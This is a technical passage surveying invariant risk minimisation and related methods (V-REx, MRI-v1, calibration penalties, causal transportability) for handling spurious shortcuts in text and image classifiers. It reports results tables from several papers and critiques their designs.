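### Three kinds of shortcut

DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, turns each text into 768 numbers, and training adjusts only a linear layer on top. The three tasks are to predict whether readers found a book review helpful, which of four topics a news article covers, and whether a film description is of a thriller or a romance. Each task has between 70,000 and 102,000 training texts, divided equally between two environments.

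- A label-generated shortcut works like colour in Colored MNIST. The experimenters insert an irrelevant word, such as "sun" or "moon", before common words like "the" and "of". The inserted word agrees with the label in 70% of texts in one environment, 90% in the other and none at test. The training labels have 20% noise.
- Under confounding, a hidden variable influences both the label and the inserted word. The word fails to match the hidden variable in 1% and 10% of training texts, and in all test texts.
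- Selection inserts nothing. Instead, the experimenters choose which texts to keep. For example, long romances and short thrillers make up 70% and 90% of the film descriptions in the two training environments, while the test set has only short romances and long thrillers.

| Shortcut | Task | ERM, shortcut as in training | IRMv1, shortcut as in training | ERM, reversed | IRMv1, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
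| Label-generated | Reviews | 81.4% | 75.8% | 11.7% | 67.2% |
| Label-generated | News | 81.0% | 76.9% | 41.7% | 79.8% |
| Label-generated | Films | 81.2% | 79.0% | 14.7% | 72.8% |
| Confounding | Reviews | 86.9% | 83.3% | 50.1% | 63.8% |
| Confounding | News | 86.2% | 74.5% | 24.4% | 69.9% |
| Confounding | Films | 74.0% | 71.8% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| Selection | Reviews | 84.3% | 78.8% | 54.4% | 72.1% |
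| Selection | News | 92.6% | 88.1% | 75.6% | 83.6% |
| Selection | Films | 79.4% | 71.6% | 20.9% | 70.1% |

After the reversal, IRMv1 beat ERM in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. While the shortcut still held, it was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate than ERM. IRMv1 probably still relied partly on the shortcuts, since its accuracy fell after the reversal in eight of the nine cases, by up to 19.5 points.

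The penalty weight, λ = 100, came from a search that compared accuracies on the reversed data, so this is another case of oracle selection. Values between 50 and 125 usually gave similar results. But the search casts some doubt on the results for confounding. It covered four levels of label noise and two strengths of correlation, and ERM was ahead in all 12 combinations of task and noise level, by 2 to 5 points at λ = 100. The paper states that IRMv1 consistently did better and does not explain the disagreement. The gains on the other two kinds of shortcut are better supported.

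### The gap between environments and the label noise

A further experiment held the average reliability of the label-generated and selection shortcuts at 85% and varied the gap between the two environments. With no gap, IRMv1 behaved like ERM. With a small gap, it often started to discard the shortcut, and its accuracy after the reversal tended to rise as the gap widened. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* reports a similar pattern on Colored MNIST, where accuracy on the worst group of images rose for both methods as the environments became more diverse, but rose more for IRM.

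Label noise mattered more to ERM than to IRMv1. These are accuracies after the reversal for the label-generated shortcut, from the search described above, with λ = 100:

| Label noise | Reviews, ERM | Reviews, IRMv1 | News, ERM | News, IRMv1 | Films, ERM | Films, IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41.2% | 67.6% | 80.7% | 73.3% | 51.6% | 68.5% |
| 10% | 24.8% | 67.1% | 64.5% | 78.2% | 35.0% | 71.6% |
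| 20% | 11.2% | 67.2% | 41.0% | 80.2% | 14.9% | 73.3% |
| 25% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 30.9% | 80.5% | 7.5% | 73.8% |

As in Colored MNIST, the experimenters add the noise before assigning the shortcut, so ERM relies more on the inserted word as the noise increases. Without noise, ERM did better than IRMv1 on the news articles, whose topics are easy to recognise, even though the shortcut was reversed. A large gain from IRM therefore requires a shortcut strong enough to mislead ERM.

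### Gender and actors' names

The same paper tests two more realistic shortcuts. Bias in Bios is a collection of about 400,000 short biographies, and the task is to distinguish a mostly male profession from a mostly female one. In the two training environments, 99% and 80% of the people have the usual gender for their profession, and at test none do. The model must infer gender from names, pronouns and similar clues. The training labels again have noise, this time 25%.

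Over ten pairs of professions, average accuracy after the reversal was 43.4% for ERM and 78.8% for IRMv1. The gain was larger for professions with similar biographies (from 28.3% to 72.3%) than for dissimilar ones (from 58.4% to 85.3%), probably because gender is more useful when little else distinguishes the professions. IRMv1 was still slightly worse than guessing for attorneys and paralegals, though it raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%. For DJs and paralegals, its gain of 6.6 points was only half the standard deviation between runs.

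ActorCorr uses film reviews in which Morgan Freeman's name goes with positive opinions and Adam Sandler's with negative ones. The names occur in only 5% of reviews, and they agree with the label every time in one training environment and 85% of the time in the other. The models are tested on three versions of each review: the original, one with the name that fits the label, and one with the misleading name. Only the misleading version reverses the correlation, and on it ERM was right 57.4% of the time and IRMv1, with λ = 100, 67.1%. On the original reviews, IRMv1 was less accurate (71.6%) than ERM (75.9%).

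| Method | Accuracy over all three conditions | Points lost to a misleading name, negative reviews | Points lost to a misleading name, positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9% | 22.1 | 15.1 |
| IRMv1, λ = 10 | 74.5% | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| IRMv1, λ = 50 | 73.2% | 13.4 | 3.1 |
| IRMv1, λ = 100 | 70.4% | 14.8 | −5.1 |

At λ = 100, adding Sandler's name to a positive review made the model more likely to classify it correctly. The penalty had overcorrected for one name but left much of the other's effect. The paper suggests that the pretrained encoder associates the two names with sentiment to different degrees, so no single λ suits both. Averaging over the two classes would hide this because the opposite effects partly cancel.

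### Why this setting may suit IRM

Several features of these experiments probably help IRM. The linear layer has 768 weights for the two-class tasks and 3,072 for the news articles, so there are between 33 and 104 training texts per weight. With 20% label noise, such a model cannot memorise its training data, so the penalty does not vanish as it would if the model fit every label.

The label-generated shortcut is also simple. The encoder averages over all the words in a text, so inserting the same word many times should shift the average in roughly the same direction in every text. With two words, the shortcut is close to one-dimensional, and in the linear theory, ruling out one spurious dimension takes at least two environments. The news task uses four words, but all four become more reliable together, so no useful combination of them has the same relation to the label in both environments.

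The classes are balanced in every environment as well. Suppose a phrase is three times as common in descriptions of romances as in those of thrillers. A film whose description contains the phrase is a romance with probability 0.75 if half of the films are romances, and 0.92 if 80% are. If the class balance differed this way between two environments, IRM's constraint would reject the phrase, although it appears in descriptions of romances equally often in both.

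This explanation is an inference from the theory that the experiments do not test directly. The paper's discussion supports parts of it. The discussion describes the design as a controlled linear setting, warns that larger models may satisfy the penalty without generalising better, and says that real shortcuts are more diffuse than inserted words. It also covers the problem with changing class proportions, but not how many dimensions the shortcuts have.

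### Toxic comments in 2020

An earlier study used a similar model with much less success, so a small number of trainable weights cannot be the whole explanation. *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (Adragna, Creager and colleagues, 2020) trained a linear classifier on top of a fixed text encoder to detect toxic online comments. The spurious feature was whether a comment concerned a particular demographic group. It had the same flip rates as Colored MNIST, so the correlation reversed between training and test.

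They then repeated the experiment with an extra input that told the model directly whether the comment concerned the group. These are the accuracies after the reversal:

| Group | ERM | IRMv1 | ERM, group given | IRMv1, group given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 48.2% | 58.1% | 38.8% | 56.0% |
| Muslim | 48.6% | 57.0% | 40.2% | 55.5% |
| LGBTQ | 55.7% | 60.5% | 41.3% | 58.4% |
| Neurodiverse | 63.0% | 62.5% | 47.0% | 56.8% |

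Without the extra input, IRMv1 gained about 5 to 10 points for three of the groups and nothing for the fourth. Adragna and colleagues estimate that a model unaffected by the shortcut could reach about 80%. They chose the settings for both methods partly by accuracy on the reversed data, so a poor selection rule does not explain the shortfall.

Giving the models the group directly widened IRMv1's lead to between 10 and 17 points, mainly because ERM got worse. This supports the idea that IRM's advantage is largest when the shortcut is easy to read from the input, because ERM relies less on a shortcut it has to infer from many different words.

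Adragna and colleagues also tested which invariant feature IRMv1 had found by replacing the encoder with either the sum or the average of a comment's word vectors. With the sum, IRMv1 was 62.3% accurate after the reversal, but with the average it was 50% accurate in both training and testing. Only the sum grows with comment length, so they conclude that the model had relied on length. Length may predict toxicity in all three environments, but it does not cause toxicity and could fail as a predictor on a site that limits comment length.

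The result has another possible explanation. Averaging also makes all the text features much smaller relative to the input that gives the group. A penalty on large weights would then make it harder for a classifier to use any of the text, as in the cows-and-camels problem. ERM's accuracy of 12% with averaged vectors fits this explanation, because it is close to the 10% expected from using the group alone.

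### Natural language inference in 2021

In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* (2021), Dranker, He and Belinkov trained the whole language model on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). They started with an artificial problem and moved in steps to real shortcuts, reversing the correlation at test each time.

In the artificial problem, each sentence is a single letter, and an extra letter serves as the shortcut. The next experiment trained BERT, a larger relative of DistilBERT, on real sentence pairs with artificial tokens inserted. The last used two shortcuts already present in the data: the hypothesis alone often gives away the answer, for instance because it contains a negation, and two sentences with many words in common usually have the same meaning.

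To create environments for the real shortcuts, they trained a weak model whose only input was the shortcut and sorted the examples by whether the model predicted them correctly. They then mixed the two groups so that the shortcut was right for 70% of the examples it applied to in one environment and 90% in the other.

| Shortcut | ERM, shortcut mostly or always right | IRMv1, same data | ERM, reversed | IRMv1, reversed |
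|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra letter | 85.3% | 75.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Inserted token | 93.5% | 92.3% | 79.2% | 83.5% |
| Hypothesis alone | 97.4% | 91.4% | 62.6% | 65.1% |
| Word overlap (F1 score) | 96.7 | 95.4 | 62.7 | 64.1 |

IRMv1 solved the artificial problem perfectly, but it gained only about four points with inserted tokens and 1.5 to 2.5 points with real shortcuts. The gains with real shortcuts are similar to or smaller than the standard deviations across IRMv1 runs, which were 2.3 and 3.9 points.

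One reason for the small gain with inserted tokens is that ERM left less room for improvement. A model trained without the tokens was about 89% accurate, while the token was right only 80% of the time in training, so the sentences already predicted the label better than the token did. IRMv1 still closed less than half of the gap between ERM and that model. For the real shortcuts, the reversed examples may also be harder in themselves, because people disagreed more often about the right answers to those in the hypothesis data.

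Dranker and colleagues then varied three properties of the training data. IRMv1 handled the reversal better when more examples contained the shortcut. As the shortcut became more reliable in training, both methods got worse, but ERM fell further. With small training sets, ERM did better on both real shortcuts, and some IRMv1 runs collapsed to near-chance accuracy in training.

They also tested IRMv1 on two existing benchmarks designed to expose shortcuts. It did no better than ERM on one and worse on the other. They suspect these benchmarks contain different shortcuts from those that varied between the training environments.

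### Environments that hide the shortcut

On coloured digits, too, IRM's success depends on how the environments are made. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift*, Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2020) gave each digit two colours of its own in training. They built one test set with new colours and another that reversed the training correlation by swapping the colours between digits.

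To test IRM, one paper kept two classes of digit and divided the training data in two ways. One used four environments, each with a single colour per digit. The other used two environments, in which each digit's two colours were split 60:40 and 40:60. The paper reports that IRM never did better than ERM, but gives no figures. A network trained on greyscale images worked perfectly.

This failure follows from the design. Each colour appeared with only one digit throughout the training data, so its flip rate was zero in every environment. Changing how often a colour appears does not change which digit it predicts. A classifier based on colour therefore satisfies IRM's constraint and makes no training errors. Galstyan and colleagues believe that no method could identify the spurious feature in their setting without being told what it is. Their own method is given the colour of each image.

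### Label noise and ordinary benchmarks

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, made a broader comparison with ERM, asking whether methods such as IRM help because they resist label noise. Their argument concerns models large enough to memorise the training examples they would otherwise get wrong. Suppose the shortcut matches the true label in 850 of 1,000 training examples. Without noise, a model that follows the shortcut must memorise 150 exceptions, and one that follows the invariant features has none to memorise. If random noise then changes a quarter of the labels, the numbers rise to 325 and 250. Using the invariant features now reduces the number of memorised examples by only 75 instead of 150, so the model is more likely to learn a simple shortcut.

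Their results on the reversed Colored MNIST environment fit this account. Without label noise, ERM reached 97.1% accuracy and IRMv1 96.8%. With 25% noise in the training labels, ERM fell to 39.5% and IRMv1 to 73.2%. They chose the settings for both methods using some data from the test environment.

The advantage did not carry over to more realistic datasets. In Waterbirds, the shortcut is again the background. In CelebA, the task is to predict whether a person is blond, and the shortcut is gender. In CivilComments, the task is to predict whether a comment is toxic, and the shortcut is mentions of Black identity. The versions marked with a plus sign have two training environments that differ slightly in how many examples contradict the shortcut. The scores are for the worst group, the combination of label and shortcut on which the model is least accurate.

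| Dataset | ERM, no added noise | IRMv1, no added noise | ERM, 10% noise | IRMv1, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.7% | 87.0% | 61.4% | 58.8% |
| Waterbirds+ | 81.5% | 78.5% | 64.6% | 63.3% |
| CelebA+ | 71.7% | 75.4% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| CivilComments | 89.8% | 89.2% | 67.9% | 66.9% |
| CivilComments+ | 69.2% | 60.3% | 59.8% | 54.8% |

None of these test sets reverses the correlation overall. Waterbirds, for example, removes it by showing each type of bird equally often on land and on water. The worst group usually contains examples that contradict the shortcut, so relying on the shortcut still lowers a model's score. But every group also appears in training, so the model has already seen examples of this kind.

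Qiao and Low suggest that pretrained networks need less training and so memorise less noise, and that real shortcuts may be harder to learn than colour. They also note that the environments in the plus versions are very alike. From the image counts, about 3.4% and 6.6% of the images in the two Waterbirds+ training environments contradict the background shortcut, a gap of about 3.2 points, though Qiao and Low put it below two. If the penalty scales with the square of the gap, as in the two-bit model, a 3.2-point gap gives only about a tenth of the penalty from Colored MNIST's ten-point gap.

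They also tested four datasets whose environments differ but do not reverse a correlation. One of these, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. On PACS, ERM beat IRMv1 by 1.6 points with 10% label noise and by 3.5 points with 25%. Most of the datasets in DomainBed also lack a reversal.

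## Which changes to the method help against a reversal?

IRM's failures have several causes, so a change that fixes one may do nothing for another. For example, a different penalty can exclude the predictor that uses colour at α = 0.1, but it can't make up for missing environments or stop a large network from memorising its training data.

### Comparing losses between environments

Risk extrapolation (REx), which Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, compares the environments' losses instead of their gradients. REx and *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* both use the fact that a predictor's risk is linear in the data distribution. A weighted average of the risks in two environments is therefore the risk in a mixture of the two. REx also allows negative weights, as long as the weights sum to 1, so the weighted sum can represent the risk in an environment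 outside the training range.

In the two-bit model, weighting the training environments β = 0.1 and β = 0.2 by −7 and 8 gives the reversed environment, β = −0.7 + 1.6 = 0.9. The ERM solution's training losses are 0.167 and 0.269. The same weights give −7 × 0.167 + 8 × 0.269, or about 0.98, which is its actual loss after the reversal. Its failure can therefore be predicted from the training losses.

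One version of REx minimises the highest risk over all such combinations, with a lower limit on the weights. If the limit is −1, the combinations reach β = 0.3, and the solution is the predictor ERM would learn there. The digit determines the sign of its output, so it is 75% accurate after a reversal. If the limit is −3, the combinations reach β = 0.5, and the solution is the digit-only predictor. This version can be hard to train because the environment with the highest risk may change between steps, which changes the gradient abruptly.

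The simpler version, V-REx, adds the variance of the risks to the training loss:

minimise the sum over environments of R_e(f) + κ × (the variance of the R_e(f)).

When the penalty weight κ is very large, the training losses must be equal. For a fixed predictor, the loss is linear in β, so if it is the same at two values of β, it is the same at all of them, including β = 0.9 and β = 0.5. At β = 0.5, colour does not help prediction and the best predictor uses only the digit. With exact averages, V-REx therefore selects the digit-only predictor for any two different training values of β. This holds for any label noise below one half, and for both logistic and squared loss.

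V-REx rejects the predictor that scalar IRM wrongly selects at α = 0.1, because its losses in the two training environments differ (0.151 and 0.167). The table compares the two methods on that problem, with training flip rates of 0.2 and 0.25. As before, a is the output when digit and colour both point to +1, and b is the output when the digit points to +1 and the colour to −1.

| Penalty weight | IRMv1: a, b | IRMv1: loss at β = 0.9 | V-REx: a, b | V-REx: loss at β = 0.9 |
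|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.938, 0.446 | 0.30 | 0.938, 0.446 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.946, 0.396 | 0.33 | 0.908, 0.594 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 0.955, 0.308 | 0.37 | 0.842, 0.749 | 0.19 |
| No limit | 0.956, 0.294 | 0.38 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.18 |

The two penalties have different scales, so the settings in each row are not equally strict, but a larger weight clearly has opposite effects for the two. Chen and colleagues showed that no choice of λ could solve this problem for IRMv1. They use the REx penalty as a third objective alongside the loss and the IRMv1 penalty.

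V-REx also avoids the barrier that can trap IRMv1 near the zero predictor. Every digit-only predictor aX₁ has the same loss in both environments, so its V-REx penalty is zero. The loss alone therefore determines a, and gradient descent can increase a steadily from zero.

The penalty is still weak when the training environments are similar. On the original Colored MNIST problem, the penalty on the ERM solution is the variance of its risks, which is about 0.26 times the square of the gap between the flip rates. Halving the gap therefore divides the penalty by four, as it does with IRMv1.

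### When some environments are noisier

V-REx works in the two-bit model because the digit-only predictor has the same loss everywhere. If label noise varies, it does not. Suppose that the digit's flip rate is 0.3 in the environment with β = 0.1 and 0.2 in the environment with β = 0.2. The predictor 0.5 X₁ has losses of 0.425 and 0.325, so V-REx penalises it. Colour is more reliable where the digit is less reliable, and a predictor can use this to balance its losses. The best predictor with equal losses is about

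0.46 X₁ + 0.42 X₂,

with a loss of 0.24 in each environment. If colour's flip rate then rises to 0.9 and the digit's is 0.25, the loss is 0.72, almost twice the 0.375 of the predictor 0.5 X₁.

IRM's original constraint would also reject the digit here, since its expected label differs between the environments. But V-REx can fail even where IRM succeeds. In the 2019 example, Y = X₁ + noise and X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1, and both X₁ and the noise in Y have variance σ², which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The predictor w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ has a mean squared error of

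σ² × [(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + (1 − w₂)²] + w₂².

This expression is the same for both values of σ² only if the square bracket is zero, which requires w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. V-REx with a large κ therefore discards the cause and predicts Y from its effect. If X₂ later became −Y plus noise, the mean squared error at σ² = 10 would be 81, compared with 10 for IRM's predictor, X₁.

### Averages for each label

Huh and Baidya replace IRM's condition with its mirror image. IRM requires the expected label for a given output to be the same in every environment. Their condition, called MRI, requires the expected output for a given label to be the same. In the practical version, MRI-v1, the average product of output and label must be equal across environments:

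E_e[f(X) Y] is the same for every training environment e.

IRMv1 compares two averages within each environment, one of which is the average product of the label and the prediction. MRI-v1 instead compares this average product between environments. In the two-bit model, the predictor pX₁ + qX₂ has an average product of p(1 − 2α) + q(1 − 2β). If α is the same in every environment and β varies, the average products are equal only when q = 0, so the predictor must give colour (X₂) no weight.

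For a linear model, the MRI-v1 constraint is linear in the weights and the loss is convex, so the problem has a single minimum. On Huh and Baidya's regression problem, MRI-v1 reached the invariant optimum from every starting point, unlike IRMv1.

Huh and Baidya also report these test results for networks on the original Colored MNIST and on their version with cleaner labels.

| Method | Original: loss | Original: accuracy | Cleaner labels: loss | Cleaner labels: accuracy |
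|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.44 | 10% | 0.73 | 80% |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.69 | 66% | 0.47 | 91% |
| MRI-v1, usual penalty | 0.66 | 63% | 0.40 | 86% |
| MRI-v1, augmented Lagrangian | 0.64 | 65% | 0.29 | 90% |
| Oracle | 0.58 | 74% | 0.24 | 94% |

MRI-v1 has a lower loss than IRMv1 trained with the same solver, but its accuracy is the same or slightly lower. The improvement in loss is largest with cleaner labels, where a predictor that uses colour can pass the scalar test. On the original version, MRI-v1's loss is 0.64, only a little better than the 0.69 of a model that always outputs zero. MRI-v1 also depends less on the solver and never ended at the zero predictor, even with the usual penalty.

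MRI requires the labels and the invariant features to have the same distributions in every environment. In the 2019 example, the variance of Y doubles from one environment to the other. The average product of label and prediction is then σ²(w₁ + 2w₂), which is constant only if w₁ = −2w₂, and the best predictor that meets this condition is zero. MRI-v1 also fails in the two-bit example with varying label noise, where keeping the average product equal across environments requires equal weights on digit and colour.

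Neither IRMv1 nor MRI-v1 improved accuracy on photographs. Huh and Baidya tested them on birds and people from VLCS, and on opossums and raccoons from the wildlife-camera dataset of Beery and colleagues. On VLCS, test accuracy was 75% for ERM, 74% for IRMv1 and 71% for MRI-v1. On the wildlife-camera dataset, all three were below 40%, which is worse than guessing. Huh and Baidya point out that IRMv1 and MRI-v1 both need inputs that overlap between environments, and these datasets have little overlap.

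### Calibration in every environment

Another fix is to restore calibration in every environment, the condition that IRMv1 weakened. Wald, Feder and colleagues do this by adding a penalty on calibration errors to ordinary training. The penalty applies to each output separately, so the errors can no longer cancel.

The two-bit model at α = 0.1 shows the difference. The calculation takes the squared difference between each output and its average label, weights it by how often that output occurs, and adds up the results over both training environments.

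| Predictor | Summed IRMv1 penalty | Summed squared calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0000035 | 0.0020 |
| Scalar IRM's solution | 0 | 0.0154 |
| Digit only, 0.8 X₁ | 0 | 0 |

IRMv1's penalty pushes training from the ERM solution towards the one below it, where the calibration penalty is almost eight times as high.

A real network rarely gives two examples exactly the same output, so a practical calibration penalty has to compare examples with similar outputs, which takes more data than estimating one average per environment. Calibration also does not guarantee the lowest worst-case loss. In the example with stamped digits, calibration would not exclude the stamp predictor, but V-REx would, because that predictor's losses differ between the two training environments.

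### Large networks and similar environments

None of these conditions prevents memorisation. A network that outputs the correct label for every training example has zero loss in every environment, the same average output for each label across environments, and perfect calibration. It therefore satisfies V-REx, MRI and the calibration condition on the training data, whether or not it uses colour on new images. Wald and colleagues' two-stage method addresses this by imposing its condition on held-out data.

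Bayesian IRM, which Lin and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses a probability distribution over models that are plausible given the limited data, instead of a single fitted model. It encourages these distributions to agree across environments, which should make the penalty less sensitive to chance patterns in one sample.

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* applies the idea behind REx to the IRMv1 penalty. The usual penalty is not linear in the data distribution, because it averages the derivative over an environment and then squares it. The paper squares the derivative for each example first:

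J_e = E_e[(the derivative of the loss on one example with respect to w, at w = 1)²].

J_e is linear in the distribution and never smaller than the usual penalty. The paper then replaces the sum of the usual penalties with one of two alternatives:

- The worst-case version takes the highest weighted combination of the J_e, where the weights sum to 1 and may be negative down to a chosen limit.
- The variance version adds the J_e together, plus a multiple of their variance.

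Both were tested with ResNet-18 on the reversed Colored MNIST environment, where ERM was 30.9% accurate:

| Method | Original penalty | Variance version | Worst-case version |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 64.7% | 68.1% | 66.8% |
| Bayesian IRM | 66.5% | 69.0% | 66.2% |
| BLOC-IRM | 67.2% | 67.0% | 67.9% |

(BLOC-IRM is a method that simplifies the inner minimisation in IRM's original problem instead of replacing it with a penalty.)

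The gains over IRMv1 are about two to four points, much smaller than IRMv1's lead over ERM. On a version of the dataset with images of clothing, the variance version raised IRMv1's accuracy by only half a point, from 74.3% to 74.8%, and the worst-case version lowered it to 73.5%. All these results are averages over three runs and rely on oracle selection.

The new penalties helped more on the linear regression problem with similar environments. When the standard deviations were 0.2 and 1, the worst-case version reduced the squared error in the causes' weights from 0.80 to 0.22 and in the effects' weights from 0.46 to 0.21. When they were 0.2 and 0.6, the errors fell less, from 1.42 to 1.01 and from 0.69 to 0.56. The paper suggests that the worst-case version did best here because the model has only ten weights, so sudden changes in the gradient matter less. The worst-case version also did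 better than the variance version with a small network on Colored MNIST, reaching 67.0% compared with 65.9%.

Squaring before averaging has a drawback that the paper does not discuss. The digit-only predictor 0.5 X₁ has a derivative of −0.25 when it is right and 0.75 when it is wrong. These average to zero, so its usual penalty is zero, but its J_e is 0.1875 in both environments. The new penalty therefore penalises label noise as well as a lack of invariance, so even a perfectly invariant predictor would not minimise it. A predictor that always outputs zero still has no penalty, so a large λ pushes all outputs towards zero. This need not reduce accuracy, which depends only on the sign of the output, and it may even discourage memorisation.

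### When the invariant features determine the label

If the digit always gives the right label, many classifiers that use colour are also solutions to ERM and IRM. The information-bottleneck penalty of Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) favours the classifier whose outputs vary least, on the principle that a representation should carry no more information than is needed to predict the label.

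In the two-bit model with α = 0, the classifier based on X₁ + 0.9 X₂ is always right, but its smallest margin is only 0.1. To compare classifiers fairly, scale each one so that its smallest margin is 1. This classifier becomes 10 X₁ + 9 X₂, and at β = 0.1 its outputs have a variance of

100 + 81 + 2 × 10 × 9 × 0.8 = 325.

The digit-only classifier X₁ has the same smallest margin and a variance of 1. The variance penalty therefore selects X₁.

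The penalty would not help if colour also matched the label every time in training, because X₂ alone would then have the same margin and variance as X₁. The penalty is also not designed for noisy labels, where colour adds information and removing it raises the training loss. Huh and Baidya tried IRM with this penalty on their images of overlapping waves, using 50 random combinations of settings, and found it did significantly worse than MRI-v1. But the invariant wave did not fully determine the label in those images, and the test did not reverse the correlation.

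### Learning the penalty weight

Several of the failures above depend on the size of λ. Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, let training choose it. They build on an earlier result that IRM's penalty is a form of total variation, a measure of how much a function changes over its domain. The function in this case is the risk, and what varies is the classifier w. IRMv1 corresponds to squaring the gradients before averaging them. An alternative averages their absolute values and then squares the result:

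risk + λ × (the average of |the gradient of the risk with respect to w|)².

In image processing, penalties based on absolute values preserve sharp edges better, and they might also preserve useful features here.

In the new method, a second network takes the model's parameters as input and outputs λ. Training alternates between updating the model to lower the whole objective and updating the second network to raise the penalty term.

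In their simulation, a spurious feature agrees with the label 99.9% of the time in the first half of the training period and 90% in the second. There are four test sets, in which it agrees 99.9%, 80%, 20% and 0.1% of the time, so the correlation is reversed in two of them. These are averages over ten runs:

| Method | Mean accuracy | Accuracy on the worst test set |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | 86.7% | 85.6% |
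| IRM with learned λ | 89.0% | 88.3% |
| Absolute-value penalty | 87.1% | 86.2% |
| Absolute-value penalty with learned λ | 89.4% | 88.8% |

Learning λ improves accuracy by two to three points with both penalties, and changing the form of the penalty matters much less. However, these accuracies are too high for the stated design. In that design, the sign of the invariant feature matches the label 80% of the time, and the spurious feature agrees with the label exactly half the time across the four test sets, so no fixed classifier could have a mean accuracy above 80%. The simulation probably used cleaner labels than the paper states, which makes it harder to judge how much room for improvement there was.

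A learned λ also can't fix the loophole in the scalar test, because the predictor that uses colour has zero penalty whatever the value of λ.

Wang and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges if step k has length 1/kᵖ, with p greater than 1, but the proof does not show that it converges to a solution. The lengths of such steps have a finite sum, so the parameters would converge whatever direction each step took.

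### Stating what may change

All the methods so far try to infer from the training environments which features are unstable. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) asks the researcher to supply part of this information. The researcher draws a causal diagram of the variables and marks which mechanisms may differ in the new environment. The method then searches the environments consistent with both the diagram and the training data for the one where a chosen classifier has the highest risk.

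For Colored MNIST, the diagram says that the greyscale digit determines the label, apart from noise, that the label influences the colour, and that digit and colour together produce the image. Only the choice of colour may change. The probability of an image z with label y in the new environment is therefore

P(y) × the sum over colours c of P_new(c | y) × P(z | c, y).

The training data provide everything except P_new(c | y), the probability of each colour given the label. In the two-bit model, the search is for the value of β with the highest risk, which is always 0 or 1 because the risk is linear in β.

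Jalaldoust and colleagues use this search to train a classifier:

1. Start with any classifier and find its worst plausible environment.
2. Generate data from that environment and add them to a collection.
3. Train a new classifier to minimise its highest risk over the whole collection.
4. Repeat until the worst environment is hardly worse than those already in the collection.

On Colored MNIST, the first generated dataset linked green almost perfectly with one label, so the classifier trained on it relied on colour and had a worst-case error close to 100%. The second dataset reversed the link. A classifier trained on both had to use the digit, and its worst-case error was about 25%, the lowest possible with this label noise.

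| Training method | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| ERM | 95% |
| Group DRO (minimises the highest risk over the training environments) | 90% |
| IRM | 65% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 25% |
| Causal method | 25% |

Jalaldoust and colleagues say the comparison is not direct, because only their method receives the diagram. The IRM result is also unusually weak. In the worst case, β = 1, the two-bit formulas imply that a classifier with a 65% error rate follows the digit in fewer than half of the cases where digit and colour conflict. The 2019 network followed the digit in about 85% of such cases, and its error rate at β = 1 would have been about 34%.

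The method needs the colour of each image as a separate variable during training. Someone who has this information and knows that colour is unstable could simply remove it, and the greyscale network does equally well. The diagram is more useful when it is less obvious what to discard. In another example, Jalaldoust and colleagues simulate a label with ten direct causes and some noise. A classifier that combines the causes with a variable W, which reveals the noise, has errors of 1% and 4% in training but up to 90% in a new environment, because the link between W and the noise may reverse. A classifier that uses only the causes has an error of 20% everywhere. Another variable, Z, is mostly a copy of the label, and according to the diagram, the way it arises does not change. A classifier that uses only Z has errors of 3% and 5% in training and a worst-case error of about 5%, so restricting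 the model to direct causes would have raised the worst-case error to 20%.

### What better penalties cannot detect

Rosenfeld and colleagues' objections to IRM apply to many of these alternatives. In the Gaussian example with two training environments, the classifier that uses the sum of the two spurious features is calibrated and has the same loss and the same average output for each label in both environments. It therefore satisfies the criteria of V-REx, MRI-v1 and a calibration penalty, although it fails after a reversal.

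As with IRM, a suitable third environment would exclude it. Huh and Baidya prove that for linear models, MRI-v1 removes every spurious feature if there are more training environments than spurious features and the average products of features and label are in general position. Their proof does not need the Gaussian features or binary labels that Rosenfeld and colleagues assumed for IRM, but it requires the same number of environments.

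With nonlinear models, more environments may not be enough. The two-rule predictor behaves like the invariant predictor on almost all the training data and like ERM elsewhere. On any realistic training set, it would have the same losses, average outputs, calibration errors and output variance as the invariant predictor. Extrapolated penalties do not help here, because their negative weights change only the proportions of the training examples. Changing the proportions is enough for Colored MNIST, but it provides no evidence about combinations of features that never occurred in training.

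A method can rule out the two-rule predictor only by assuming something about inputs absent from the training data. Lu and colleagues, for example, assume that the same one-to-one function produces the inputs from hidden features in every environment. The information-bottleneck guarantee applies to linear classifiers, which cannot use one rule for some inputs and a different rule for others.

Jalaldoust and colleagues rely on the causal diagram and assume that every combination of values has a positive probability in every environment. If only the link between colour and label changes, the diagram determines what the new data will look like, so the method can train on simulated examples. But if a new camera gives every picture a blue tint that never occurred in training, the positive-probability assumption fails, and there are no data from which to simulate such pictures.
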